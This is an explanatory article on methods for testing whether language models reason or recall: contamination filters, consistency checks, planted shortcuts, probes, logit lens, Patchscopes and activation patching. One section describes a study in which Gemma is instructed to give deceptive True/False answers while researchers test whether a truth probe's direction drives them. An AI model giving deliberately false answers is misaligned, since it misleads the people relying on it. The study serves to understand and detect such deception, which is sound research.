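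Many of the problems are altered versions of published ones, which makes it easier to detect when a model has merely copied the published solution. For example, a 2020 paper worked out a property of black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem asked for the same property in four dimensions. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, applied the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

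Chandra and colleagues could not rule out a leak, because some of the experts had used AI tools while solving their own problems. But there is good reason to doubt that leaks explain the result. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the experts checked again and found errors in their own solutions. If those solutions had leaked to the model, it would probably have repeated the errors.

Even when a problem's answer is unpublished, a model may recall other material that helps solve it. The agents did nearly as well without web search, even on problems that depend on detailed formulas from the literature, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of that literature. The models could still have derived the answers, since a derivation can include recalled steps. A bigger limitation here is that the agents wrote and ran programs, which produced some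 of the intermediate results. Those results never had to exist in the model's activations, so the test is better evidence about the whole system than about the model. Chandra and colleagues also graded only the final answers. They ran each agent once, so a gap of three problems could be due to chance.

### What the filters miss

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Researchers usually check for it by looking for matching words. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They flagged the 13.8% of questions for which more than 30% of the eight-word sequences turned up in the search results along with the correct answer. But a model could also learn an answer from a translation of the question or a blog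 post that explains the same problem in different words. Such a page may not share a single eight-word sequence with the original, so this check could miss it.

Reddy and Karmakar also tested six models directly to catch cases like these. They hid either one word of each question or one of the wrong options, and asked the model to fill the gap. When they hid an option, they told the model which option was correct. On average, these tests flagged 72.5% of the questions, more than five times as many as the web search.

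The higher figure is not a reliable measure of recall. The models restored the hidden word 47% of the time, but they learn to predict words from context, and someone who had never seen the exam could guess many of those words. The memory test can therefore be passed by guessing, just as the exam can. Restoring a wrong option word for word, which the models did 14% of the time, is better evidence of recall because the rest of the question seldom determines the option's wording. Even some of those options may have been easy to predict, such as a missing number in a regular series.

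Reddy and Karmakar's estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to accuracy is weaker still. They got it by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, without measuring how the models perform on uncontaminated questions.

Another kind of check tests whether the model assigns a text suspiciously high probability, as it might if it had trained on it. *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this fails. The researchers included test problems in reinforcement learning, with a reward that did not depend on matching a reference solution. The model's behaviour on those problems changed, but probability-based checks got no better at identifying them. This makes sense because training on a problem this way needn't make its published solution more probable. Many developers now train their models this way, so a clean result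 is only weak evidence that a model hasn't trained on the test problems.

Probes can detect traces of training text in a model's activations, but not reliably. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests, a probe ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it 78% of the time, where chance is 50%. On two other sets of text, its best results were 55% and 61%.

Filters can also discard answers that the model derived. A model may go from Scarlett Johansson to 1984 and from 1984 to the United States, but the filter discards its answer because the question is guessable. Shortcuts therefore may not account for all of the threefold difference in SOCRATES.

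The questions that remain may also be unrepresentative. If a subject and an answer never appear in the same document, one of them is probably obscure, and models may find it harder to combine obscure facts. Greenblatt found signs of this with Opus 4, whose two-step score with filler rose from 31% to 52% on a selection of more familiar facts. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 53% on the same selection, so the effect doesn't hold for every model. A score on filtered questions could therefore be higher or lower than the model's score on questions people normally ask.

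## Consistency when the question is changed

A consistency check involves asking a model the same question again in an altered form, whereas filters discard questions that the model could answer without working them out. The model's answer should stay the same if the edit changes only the wording, but should change to the new correct answer if the edit changes the meaning.

Testing only edits that should change the answer, or only edits that shouldn't, can be very misleading. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another. "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" doesn't imply that the senators contacted the artists, although it contains those words in that order. On pairs like this, where the second sentence repeats a stretch of the first, Meta's Llama 2 13B answered yes nearly every time,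 so it was right 99.7% of the time when the second sentence did follow and 6% of the time when it didn't. A change in the answer isn't enough either, since a model that printed random numbers would change its answer after almost every edit.

### One problem and four edits

Take the problem "A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils. It sells 20 pencils. How many pencils does it have now?" The answer is 96 - 20 = 76. A model might remember that answer, or derive it. It might also multiply the first two numbers in the text and subtract the third, which is a shortcut because it skips working out what each number counts. Each of these predicts different answers to the edited problem:

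| Edit | Recall | Shortcut | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "A shop sells 20 pencils from a stock of 12 boxes of 8." | 76, if the memory survives the new wording | 232 | 76 |
| New number: it sells 30 pencils | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| Irrelevant sentence before the sale: "5 of the boxes are red." | 76 | 91 | 76 |
| Reversed condition: it buys 20 pencils | 76 | 76 | 116 |

No single edit separates all three. The reversed condition looks best because, of the three, only derivation gives 116. But a slightly better shortcut, which adds after "buys" and subtracts after "sells", would also give 116.

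A model will pass a consistency test if it uses a shortcut that gives the right answer to every variant of the question. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes an example from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word. When a tree has fallen on a roof, "it" refers to the tree if someone needs to get it removed, and to the roof if they need to get it repaired. Training text mentions repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees, so a model could change its answer correctly by using word associations.

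Edits can also change more than the experimenter intended. Replacing 12 boxes with 17 makes the multiplication harder, so a model that derives both answers may get the second one wrong more often. Yuan and colleagues added remarks such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence of each pair, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The remark changes nothing logically, but a careful reader might object that the first sentence never mentioned green or red and answer "can't tell", so the drop isn't purely a sign of shortcuts.

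### Memory and unwritten working in eleven languages

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* tested three models on edits of this kind, using 250 school mathematics questions in 11 languages. DeepSeek had trained the models, which have 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, to imitate its reasoning model R1. For each model and language, the researchers kept the questions that the model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts without written working. They then either changed one number, so that the old answer should no longer be right, or reworded and reordered the text.

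These are the results in English for the largest model, again with ten attempts per problem:

| | Without written working | With written working |
|---|---|---|
| Old answer appears after a number changes | 32% | 20% |
| Correct answer appears after a paraphrase | 81% | 99% |

With pure recall, the first figure would have been near 100%, and even 32% overstates the role of memory. About 10% of the edited problems had the same answer as the originals, and one match in ten attempts was enough to count, so some matches were probably lucky guesses. However, the number test counts any answer other than the old one as a response to the change, even if it is wrong.

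The way the researchers chose the problems also makes the paraphrase result hard to interpret. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, the problem enters the test, but ten fresh attempts would include a success only 65% of the time. Some of the drop from 100% to 81% would therefore have happened without any rewording.

The smallest model did worse in Swahili. It gave the old answer after 52% of number changes and the right answer after only 45% of paraphrases. The model may simply read Swahili badly, since it solved even fewer of the paraphrased problems (35%) when it wrote out its working, but the results could also reflect heavier reliance on memory.

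### How newer models handle altered problems

Two older studies popularized testing models on altered problems. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks, for example by asking for addition in base 9. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changed the names and numbers in school math problems and added irrelevant remarks. Models of the time did worse on the altered versions.

Recent models have much less trouble with changed numbers. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 436 calculation problems from textbooks on atmospheric science and related fields. They made 1,730 versions with new numbers and 2,180 paraphrases. None of the 16 model configurations they tested did significantly worse on either kind of variant, and the best, GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned on, solved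 97.6% of the original problems.

A memorized textbook answer would be wrong for the new numbers, so the models can't have got these scores by recalling answers. They could still have recalled methods. They answered by writing short programs, so awkward numbers didn't make a problem harder, and a remembered formula was often enough.

Ran and colleagues tested models on problems in which one condition had been changed so that the usual method no longer applied. Before running the models, they worked out the wrong answer that the usual method would give. Among problems whose original version a model had solved, the failure rate on the changed version ranged from 3% to 36% across nine configurations. On the clearest example, seven of the nine gave exactly the predicted wrong answer.

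A prediction like this is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy. A harder problem might cause many kinds of error, but it would be unlikely to cause that particular one by chance. The models were still calculating and may have carried out every step of the usual method correctly, but they didn't check whether it applied. DeepSeek V4 Pro made a similar mistake on a problem about pollution on a "totally overcast night". It treated the air as stable because night air usually is, but cloud slows the cooling that makes it stable.

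Changing the format of a question can also change the score. Ran and colleagues gave models 670 problems from an older test, once with four options and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option 94.5% of the time, but without options it got within 20% of the right value only 62% of the time. Faulty answer keys explain part of such gaps, but a gap of 12 to 27 points remained across the models after the researchers removed the faulty questions and corrected for guessing. Models often calculated the same wrong value in both formats, but when given options they picked the nearest one, which was sometimes correct.

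A model may also miss a change because it corrects the question without saying so. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on definitions that researchers had altered to be wrong. Every model accepted 69 of them. The two models that reasoned before answering both accepted another 78 that at least one other model rejected. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a definition that omitted a condition about when a computer loads pages of memory, even though it had supplied that condition in its reasoning. Since it knew the condition, this failure doesn't show that it would get the concept wrong elsewhere. People would probably miss some of these changes too.

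### Shortcuts planted in training

Researchers have to guess which shortcuts a commercial model could have learned in training. If they train a small model themselves, they can create a shortcut deliberately by making some signal match the right answer throughout training. They can then test the model on questions where the signal and the right answer differ, and see which of the two it follows.

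In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 11 million parameters to evaluate nested expressions, writing out every step and keeping only the last digit of each result. In one experiment, the model had to evaluate an expression Z, square the result twice and add a number Y. The researchers chose Y so that the final answer always equalled the value of Z. If Z is 3, squaring gives 9, squaring again gives 1 (the last digit of 81), and adding a Y of 2 gives 3. The model could get this answer by doing the final addition or by copying the 3 from earlier in its working.

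The model got every answer right on new expressions with the tie intact. Then the researchers chose Y at random. If Y is 5, the right answer is 6, but copying still gives 3. Accuracy fell to 7%, and 92.7% of the answers were the copied value. Writing out the steps made this shortcut possible, because the working contained the value to copy. A second model, which was given only the current subproblem at each step and so had no access to Z, got 87.3% right on the same test.

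Another planted signal was whether the final answer fell at an odd or even position in the text, and the model followed it 90.3% of the time. Someone checking a finished model with paraphrases and new numbers probably wouldn't think to test for this. Across six such experiments, the model followed the planted signal between 69.7% and 99.3% of the time. We can't infer from these figures how often large models use shortcuts, because these models were tiny and the signals were always reliable during training. But the results show that a model can score perfectly on new questions of the familiar kind while almost never doing the intended computation.

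### Asking the same question several times

An easier check is to ask the same question repeatedly. Self-consistency randomly samples several answers from a model and uses the most common one. This works well if the correct answer is the most likely and the errors are scattered. If one wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, voting makes the final answer less reliable. With two possible answers and a 70% chance of the wrong one on each attempt, the majority answer from five attempts will be wrong 84% of the time.

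Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, tested majority voting on small models trained on data with planted shortcuts. In one task the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, but in 70% of the training examples the label depended only on whether the first number was at least 5. On test questions where the two rules disagreed, the model was right 3.2% of the time and gave the shortcut's answer the rest of the time. Across three such tasks, a majority vote among five samples raised accuracy on these questions only from 19.4% to 23.3%.

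The seven configurations that fell into the same trap show that agreement between different models has the same weakness. Models that learned from similar textbooks can share a shortcut.

### Probable answers and noisy working

Models decode messages with shifted letters more accurately when the answer is probable text. *Embers of Autoregression* also predicted that accuracy would depend, though less strongly, on how common the question's wording is.

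Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, studied the same task in more detail by giving GPT-4 seven-letter words encoded with every shift from 1 to 25. When it wrote out its working, GPT-4 decoded 32% of the words on average. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 70% as the answer became more probable. Accuracy also spiked at a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers, so memory seems to have helped.

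But accuracy also fell as the shift grew and then rose again between shifts of 20 and 25. This makes sense if the model was counting through the alphabet and making mistakes, because going back 25 letters is the same as going forward one. Neither a bias toward common words nor memory of popular shifts would produce that curve. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

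An error-prone computation like this will fail a strict consistency check, which would wrongly suggest that the model isn't decoding at all. If a model decodes each letter correctly 90% of the time, it gets a seven-letter word right 48% of the time, and two such words in a row only 23% of the time. The pattern of errors is better evidence. Errors that become more common as the number of steps grows suggest a noisy computation, while errors that match one simple rule suggest a shortcut. Voting can also help separate the two, because it tends to remove scattered errors and leave systematic ones.

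A model can also use more reasoning on one version of a task than another, even when its accuracy is nearly the same on both. McCoy and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to form acronyms from the first letter of each word, which is common, or from the second, which is rare. It got 100% and 99.9% right, but it produced far more hidden reasoning for the rare version. When they made a sorting task harder by using only words that start with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Because o1 dates from 2024, the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current models.

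### Defining a concept and using it

Consistency can also mean that a model's answers to different questions about one concept fit together. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to write one. The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they still misjudged about 28% of examples and failed 40% of the time both at writing examples and at editing them.

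The researchers argue that exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. Someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will make the same mistake in every haiku. A small set of questions, called a keystone, can therefore rule out every human misunderstanding. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may pass the keystone and still have the concept wrong. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

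*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't establish understanding in people either. It also notes that the study had no human comparison group, a serious gap because without one we can't tell how unusual the models' failures are. Its third complaint, that the published error rates are doubled, is true of the classification figure, 0.55, which Mancoridis and colleagues scaled so that 1 means chance. But the post also halves the figures for writing and editing, which they had not doubled.

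Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the first objection. They required models to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition, and found that later performance improved only modestly. They also had models judge their own examples in a separate conversation. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini, a reasoning model, about 1.5% of the time, so GPT-4o's rate of self-contradiction isn't a general feature of language models. Defining a concept and applying it are also different tasks, and a model that fails to apply a concept may still have defined it correctly by more than luck.

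### A rule that matches so far

The keystone argument depends on having a short list of possible mistakes. Without one, no finite set of tests can settle which rule a model follows. In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated this problem with a function called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both rules equally well. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5, but the person's past answers don't show which rule they were following.

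A model that has passed every addition test up to some size could still be computing quus, a function that matches addition up to a limit and gives different answers beyond it. Testing larger numbers doesn't rule this out, because there is always another version of quus that differs from addition just beyond the largest number tested.

In practice, a well-chosen test can still eliminate a particular rival. Asking for 68 + 57 is enough to rule out Kripke's function, which gives 5 instead of 125. Infinitely many others remain, but we have no reason to take most of them seriously, since nothing in training would push a model toward rules such as printing 5 for large sums. Training does push models toward stored answers, common answers and familiar methods, and researchers can design questions where each of these gives a different result from the correct rule.

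Random tests can also show that a model is rarely wrong. If a model fails on a share p of questions, it passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 in a row only about 5% of the time. So 300 straight passes are good evidence that a model's error rate is below 1%, but only on questions drawn in the same way.

Preferring the simplest rule that fits would favour addition over quus, but it can select the wrong rule in other cases. Yang, Li and colleagues give an example in which the task is to accept strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two strings fits every example and can be shorter than the general rule.

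Their experiments with nested expressions also compared two models, one that was given all its earlier working and one that was given only the current subproblem. On the longest calculations within the training range, both were right 99.6% of the time. On calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times longer than any in training, the model given only the current subproblem was right 99.3% of the time, while the model given all its earlier working was right 24.5% of the time.

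## Information that can be read from the model's activations

Consistency checks use only a model's answers. Researchers can also test whether the intermediate results are decodable, meaning predictable from the model's activations.

### How a probe works

The most common tool is a probe, a small trained classifier. In "(3 + 4) x 5 =", for example, the required intermediate result is 7. To find out whether it is decodable, a researcher would:

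1. Run the model on many questions of the form "(a + b) x c =", where each letter stands for a number from 0 to 9, and save the residual stream at the equals sign after a chosen layer.
2. Label each saved list of numbers with the value of a + b.
3. Train the probe to predict the label from the list.
4. Test the probe on pairs of a and b that were not in its training data.

A linear probe is one of the simplest kinds:

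probabilities of the possible sums = softmax(Wh + d)

Here h is the saved list, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B. There are 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18. For each sum, W contains 4,096 weights and d contains one extra number. Training changes W and d but not the model. A useful probe has to do much better than 10%, the accuracy it would get by always predicting 9, the most common sum.

The fourth step matters because the probe has about 78,000 weights and there are only 1,000 possible questions. If 3 and 4 appeared together in training with other multipliers, the probe could memorize 7 as the label for that pair. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer, which shows where in the model the sum becomes decodable.

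### Two readouts that need no trained classifier

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find intermediate values in DeepSeek V3. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It computes softmax(Uh), where U is the model's final scoring table and h is the stream at an earlier layer.

In GPT-2, the tokens that scored highest in the middle layers were often sensible guesses at the next word. After "GPT-3, an", they included "enormous" and "massive". The method works because each layer only adds to the stream, so information tends to keep the same format from layer to layer, though this isn't guaranteed. In one test, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, but the word ranked low until the last few layers. The model may have copied it to that position very late, or stored it there in a form that the scoring table could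 not detect.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced a refinement called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in the stream affect the final layer at the same and later positions, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. They then used this average to convert the stream into the final layer's format before applying the scoring table. The results are still mostly unreadable in the first third of the model, and the basic method can only find concepts that can be expressed as a single token.

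*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself to interpret an activation. The researchers save the activation from one prompt and run the model on a second prompt, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". At the question mark, they replace the model's activation with the saved one. The pattern makes the model likely to repeat whatever is in that position. If the activation came from the end of "(3 + 4)" and the model prints 7, the sum was available from that activation. From layer 10 onwards, this method predicted the model's next word better than the logit lens in all four models they tested.

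Other second prompts can make the model describe an activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this method to trace the last word of "Alexander the Great" through the layers. The model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. Later systems translate activations into whole sentences.

The model keeps computing after the replacement, so its output can include information that the inserted activation did not contain. If the second prompt is "The capital of X is" and the researcher inserts an activation for Texas at X, the model may print "Austin" even if that activation contained nothing about Austin. Barez and colleagues add that inserting an activation into an unfamiliar context can disrupt the model and distort the result.

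### A model trained on school mathematics

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch on computer-generated word problems with written solutions, and used probes to examine its activations. The problems described quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school, with the sentences in random order. The harder set had at least 90 trillion solution patterns, far too many for a model with about 100 million parameters to memorize. No test problem shared a solution pattern with the training data, but the model still solved about 99% of those with lengths seen in training.

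One probe predicted whether the model had already worked out everything needed to compute a given quantity. The researchers cut off the solution after some step, added the name of the quantity, and probed the last layer at the end of the name. The probe was right about 99% of the time. Another probe predicted which quantities the answer would require before the model had written any of the solution. It was about as accurate on problems of familiar length. Probes on a network with random weights did much worse.

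This is good evidence that the model keeps track of the problem and plans ahead. Its weakness is that the model could work out the quantity's status when it reads the added name, and might not have done so otherwise.

Some of the model's mistakes could also be predicted from the probes. When a correct solution included a quantity that the answer didn't need, the early probe had wrongly marked that quantity as needed in 51% to 83% of cases, depending on the test set. In wrong solutions, the readiness probe wrongly marked the first quantity that the model tried to compute too early as ready in 23% to 43% of cases, compared with an error rate of about 1% overall. A stricter probe, for quantities that were both ready and needed, was wrong in 39% to 60% of cases. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model's mistakes come mainly from such internal errors. This slightly overstates the result, because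 the readiness probe usually gave the right label even though the model made the mistake.

### Detecting errors in addition

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) studied Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary pretrained model from Google, as it added three-digit numbers. One probe used the residual stream at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the model's answer, and another used it to predict the first digit of the correct answer. In the last layers, both were right more than 90% of the time. The model's first digit was wrong in half of the examples, so a probe that detected only the model's own answer would have found the correct digit about half the time. Some information about the correct answer could therefore be decoded even when the model was about to output a wrong one.

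Sun and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's first digit would be right. The probes were over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Without further training, they were about 85% accurate on the steps of written solutions to word problems. The researchers then had the model redo the steps that a probe flagged as wrong. Of 200 flagged steps, 178 were wrong, but the model corrected at most 11.8% of those.

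### When the probe does the work itself

A probe may succeed because it has learned to compute the quantity, even if the model never did. This is a real danger with "(3 + 4) x 5", because a linear probe can add. Suppose the stream contains a and b separately, in a form that a linear probe can use. The probe can then give each possible sum s this score:

score of s = 2s(a + b) − s²

For any candidate sum s, the score is a linear function of the two numbers a and b, and the correct sum gets the highest score. If a is 3 and b is 4, the scores for 6, 7 and 8 are 48, 49 and 48. The probe would pass the test on new pairs of numbers even if the model had not added them.

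Sun and colleagues probed an early layer to check whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. In layer 5, probes could recover each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the sum was not decodable until much later. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have been able to do it in layer 5 too. The researchers concluded that the probes were probably cleaning up partial, noisy information about the sum that the model had already computed.

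A probe can also memorize. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an older language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo had no reason to represent these labels, so a probe could learn them only by memorizing them word by word. They define selectivity as:

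selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the second can memorize almost anything, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

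*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are very unlike real language because the best way to solve them is pure memorization. This is a serious limitation for arithmetic, since giving each pair of numbers a random label would expose a probe that memorizes but not one that does the addition itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes a score that reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort it needs to extract the labels.

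### When the probe picks up something else

A probe may also rely on something that is only correlated with the quantity. If every training question multiplied a sum by 5, a probe could use the final answer, 35, to predict that the sum was 7. A researcher can test for this with questions that have the same answer but different sums, such as (3 + 4) x 6 and (2 + 4) x 7. A probe that relied only on the answer, 42, would predict the same sum for both.

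Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, describe the same problem in language. Many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammar might only be identifying the word. They reverse the probe, predicting the activations from a list of properties, then drop one property at a time and measure how much worse the prediction gets. In their experiments, grammar and word identity each explained part of the activations that the other didn't. The method controls only for the correlated properties that the researcher thinks to include.

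An activation's position in the text can confound probe results, and this is easy to overlook. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether transplanting an activation into another run would lead to a correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, which preserved the link between position and success. They scored all the probes by AUC-ROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had detected more than position.

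### When a probe finds nothing

A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues tried a linear probe that produces a single number, which they rounded to the nearest digit. It predicted the digit poorly in every layer, even though other probes predicted it correctly from the same activations more than 90% of the time.

This seems to be because Gemma arranges the digits roughly in a circle, with 9 next to 0. A probe that outputs one number measures position along a straight line, so if 0 is at one end, 1 and 9 fall on the same point, as do 2 and 8. A probe that measures the angle around the circle avoids this problem and did about as well as one with 512 hidden neurons. A linear probe with separate weights for each digit, like the one for "(3 + 4) x 5", also worked.

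Simple probes may miss information that the model stores in an unexpected form. More flexible probes will find more of it, but they are also more likely to memorize or compute the answer themselves. Barez and colleagues recommend starting with simple probes and being cautious about any result that only a complex probe finds.

### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a perfect probe would show only that information is present. To find out whether a model uses it, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information and measured what happened to the model's output. If w is the direction in the activations that a linear probe relies on, they replace each activation h with:

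new h = h − (h·w ÷ w·w) w

Researchers subtract the part of the activation h that lies along the probe's direction w. They then train another probe on the result, remove its direction too, and repeat this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

Researchers tested whether BERT, an older Google model that predicts words from their context, uses the information that can be decoded from its activations. A probe, which is a classifier trained on those activations, identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy. Removing the directions that encoded parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%, so BERT was probably using parts of speech. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information had almost no effect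 on BERT's predictions. Across six such properties, how decodable a property was did not correlate significantly with how much its removal mattered.

In those tests, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing the information about where phrases begin lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, so BERT may make slight use of that information.

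Removal can also do too much damage. To erase grammatical relations, such as which word is the subject of a verb, the researchers had to remove 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. Accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%, so the result is weak evidence about grammatical relations. An unchanged output isn't conclusive either, because the model may have used the information in an earlier layer or have another copy of it.

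### A truth probe in Gemma

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. In layer 20, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC-ROC of 0.98.

To see which parts of the activations mattered, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of learned patterns called features. They ranked its 16,384 features by how closely each one matched the probe's direction. They also ranked them by how much a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. The researchers then removed different sets of features and counted how many answers changed:

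| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Features that ranked high for both probe and model | 13% to 27% |
| Features that ranked high only for the probe | 6% |
| Random features | 1% |
| The probe's entire direction | 18% |

The first row covers sets of 16 to 54 features. Although the probe was almost perfect, removing its entire direction left 82% of the answers unchanged. Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest either. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

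The contrast between the first two rows is less clear than it looks. When the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only features changed 8.5%. Choosing features with the probe also worked better when the researchers accounted for how active each feature was. Sixteen features chosen that way changed 17.6% of answers. These results come from one layer of one model on one task, so the exact percentages may not hold in other cases.

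### Counting objects in images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between the information probes can decode and the information a model uses. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count squares and rectangles in simple images. Like a language model, it has a stream at each position, but most of its positions correspond to patches of the image. An extra position gathers information from the others, and the model produces its answer there. The researchers compared probes for the total count with activation patching, which tests whether the model uses an activation by replacing it with one from another input.

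In the middle layers, probes predicted the total number of objects poorly from the patches that contained objects. But when the researchers took one of these activations from an image with two objects and put it in the same place in an image with one, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. In the last layers, probes on those patches were more than 90% accurate, but replacing the activations had no effect. At the extra position, probes were already over 90% accurate in the middle layers, but replacing the activation changed the answer only in the last layers.

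Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the model is still moving information from the image patches to the extra position, which would overwrite anything they patched in there, and that by the last layers it has finished and no longer needs the image patches. They call this explanation preliminary, and they tested only 20 pairs of images. With more objects, patching often moved the count in the right direction without reaching the correct total, which is consistent with the probes' poor accuracy in the middle layers.

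Some information that a probe can decode from a language model's activations can't affect the next token. Information in the final layer's output at any position before the last can't affect it, because no later layer exists to move that information to the last position. A probe might decode 7 with perfect accuracy from the final layer's output at the closing bracket of "(3 + 4) x 5 =", but changing that output wouldn't affect the token after the equals sign.

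## Information the model uses to reach its answer

To test whether a model infers Austin from Texas when it answers the question about Dallas, researchers change the activation that represents Texas and see whether the answer changes. The usual method is activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another prompt.

### How activation patching works

Take "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" as the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt has Oakland in place of Dallas, so its answer is Sacramento. In the standard procedure, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out, the researcher runs the model three times:

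1. Run it on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the value saved from the clean prompt and let the later layers continue as usual.

If the patched run's output moves toward Austin, the activation carries information that affects the answer. The researcher then repeats the patched run with other layers, positions and components to locate that information.

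A common score is the logit of Austin minus the logit of Sacramento. Suppose it is 4 on the clean prompt, -2 on the corrupted prompt, and 2.5 after patching. Then:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.75

The patch restored 75% of the difference between the two runs. Sacramento was about 7 times as probable as Austin before the patch, and Austin was about 12 times as probable as Sacramento after it. Recovery can be negative, because some components make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda prefer logit difference to probability partly for this reason. If Austin's probability is close to zero in the corrupted run, it can hardly fall further, so a component that lowers it would seem to have no effect.

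Patching can only find components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components that handle the person, but not those that make the model answer with a country. Patching between the Dallas and Oakland prompts won't reveal what makes the model name a capital, since both prompts require one.

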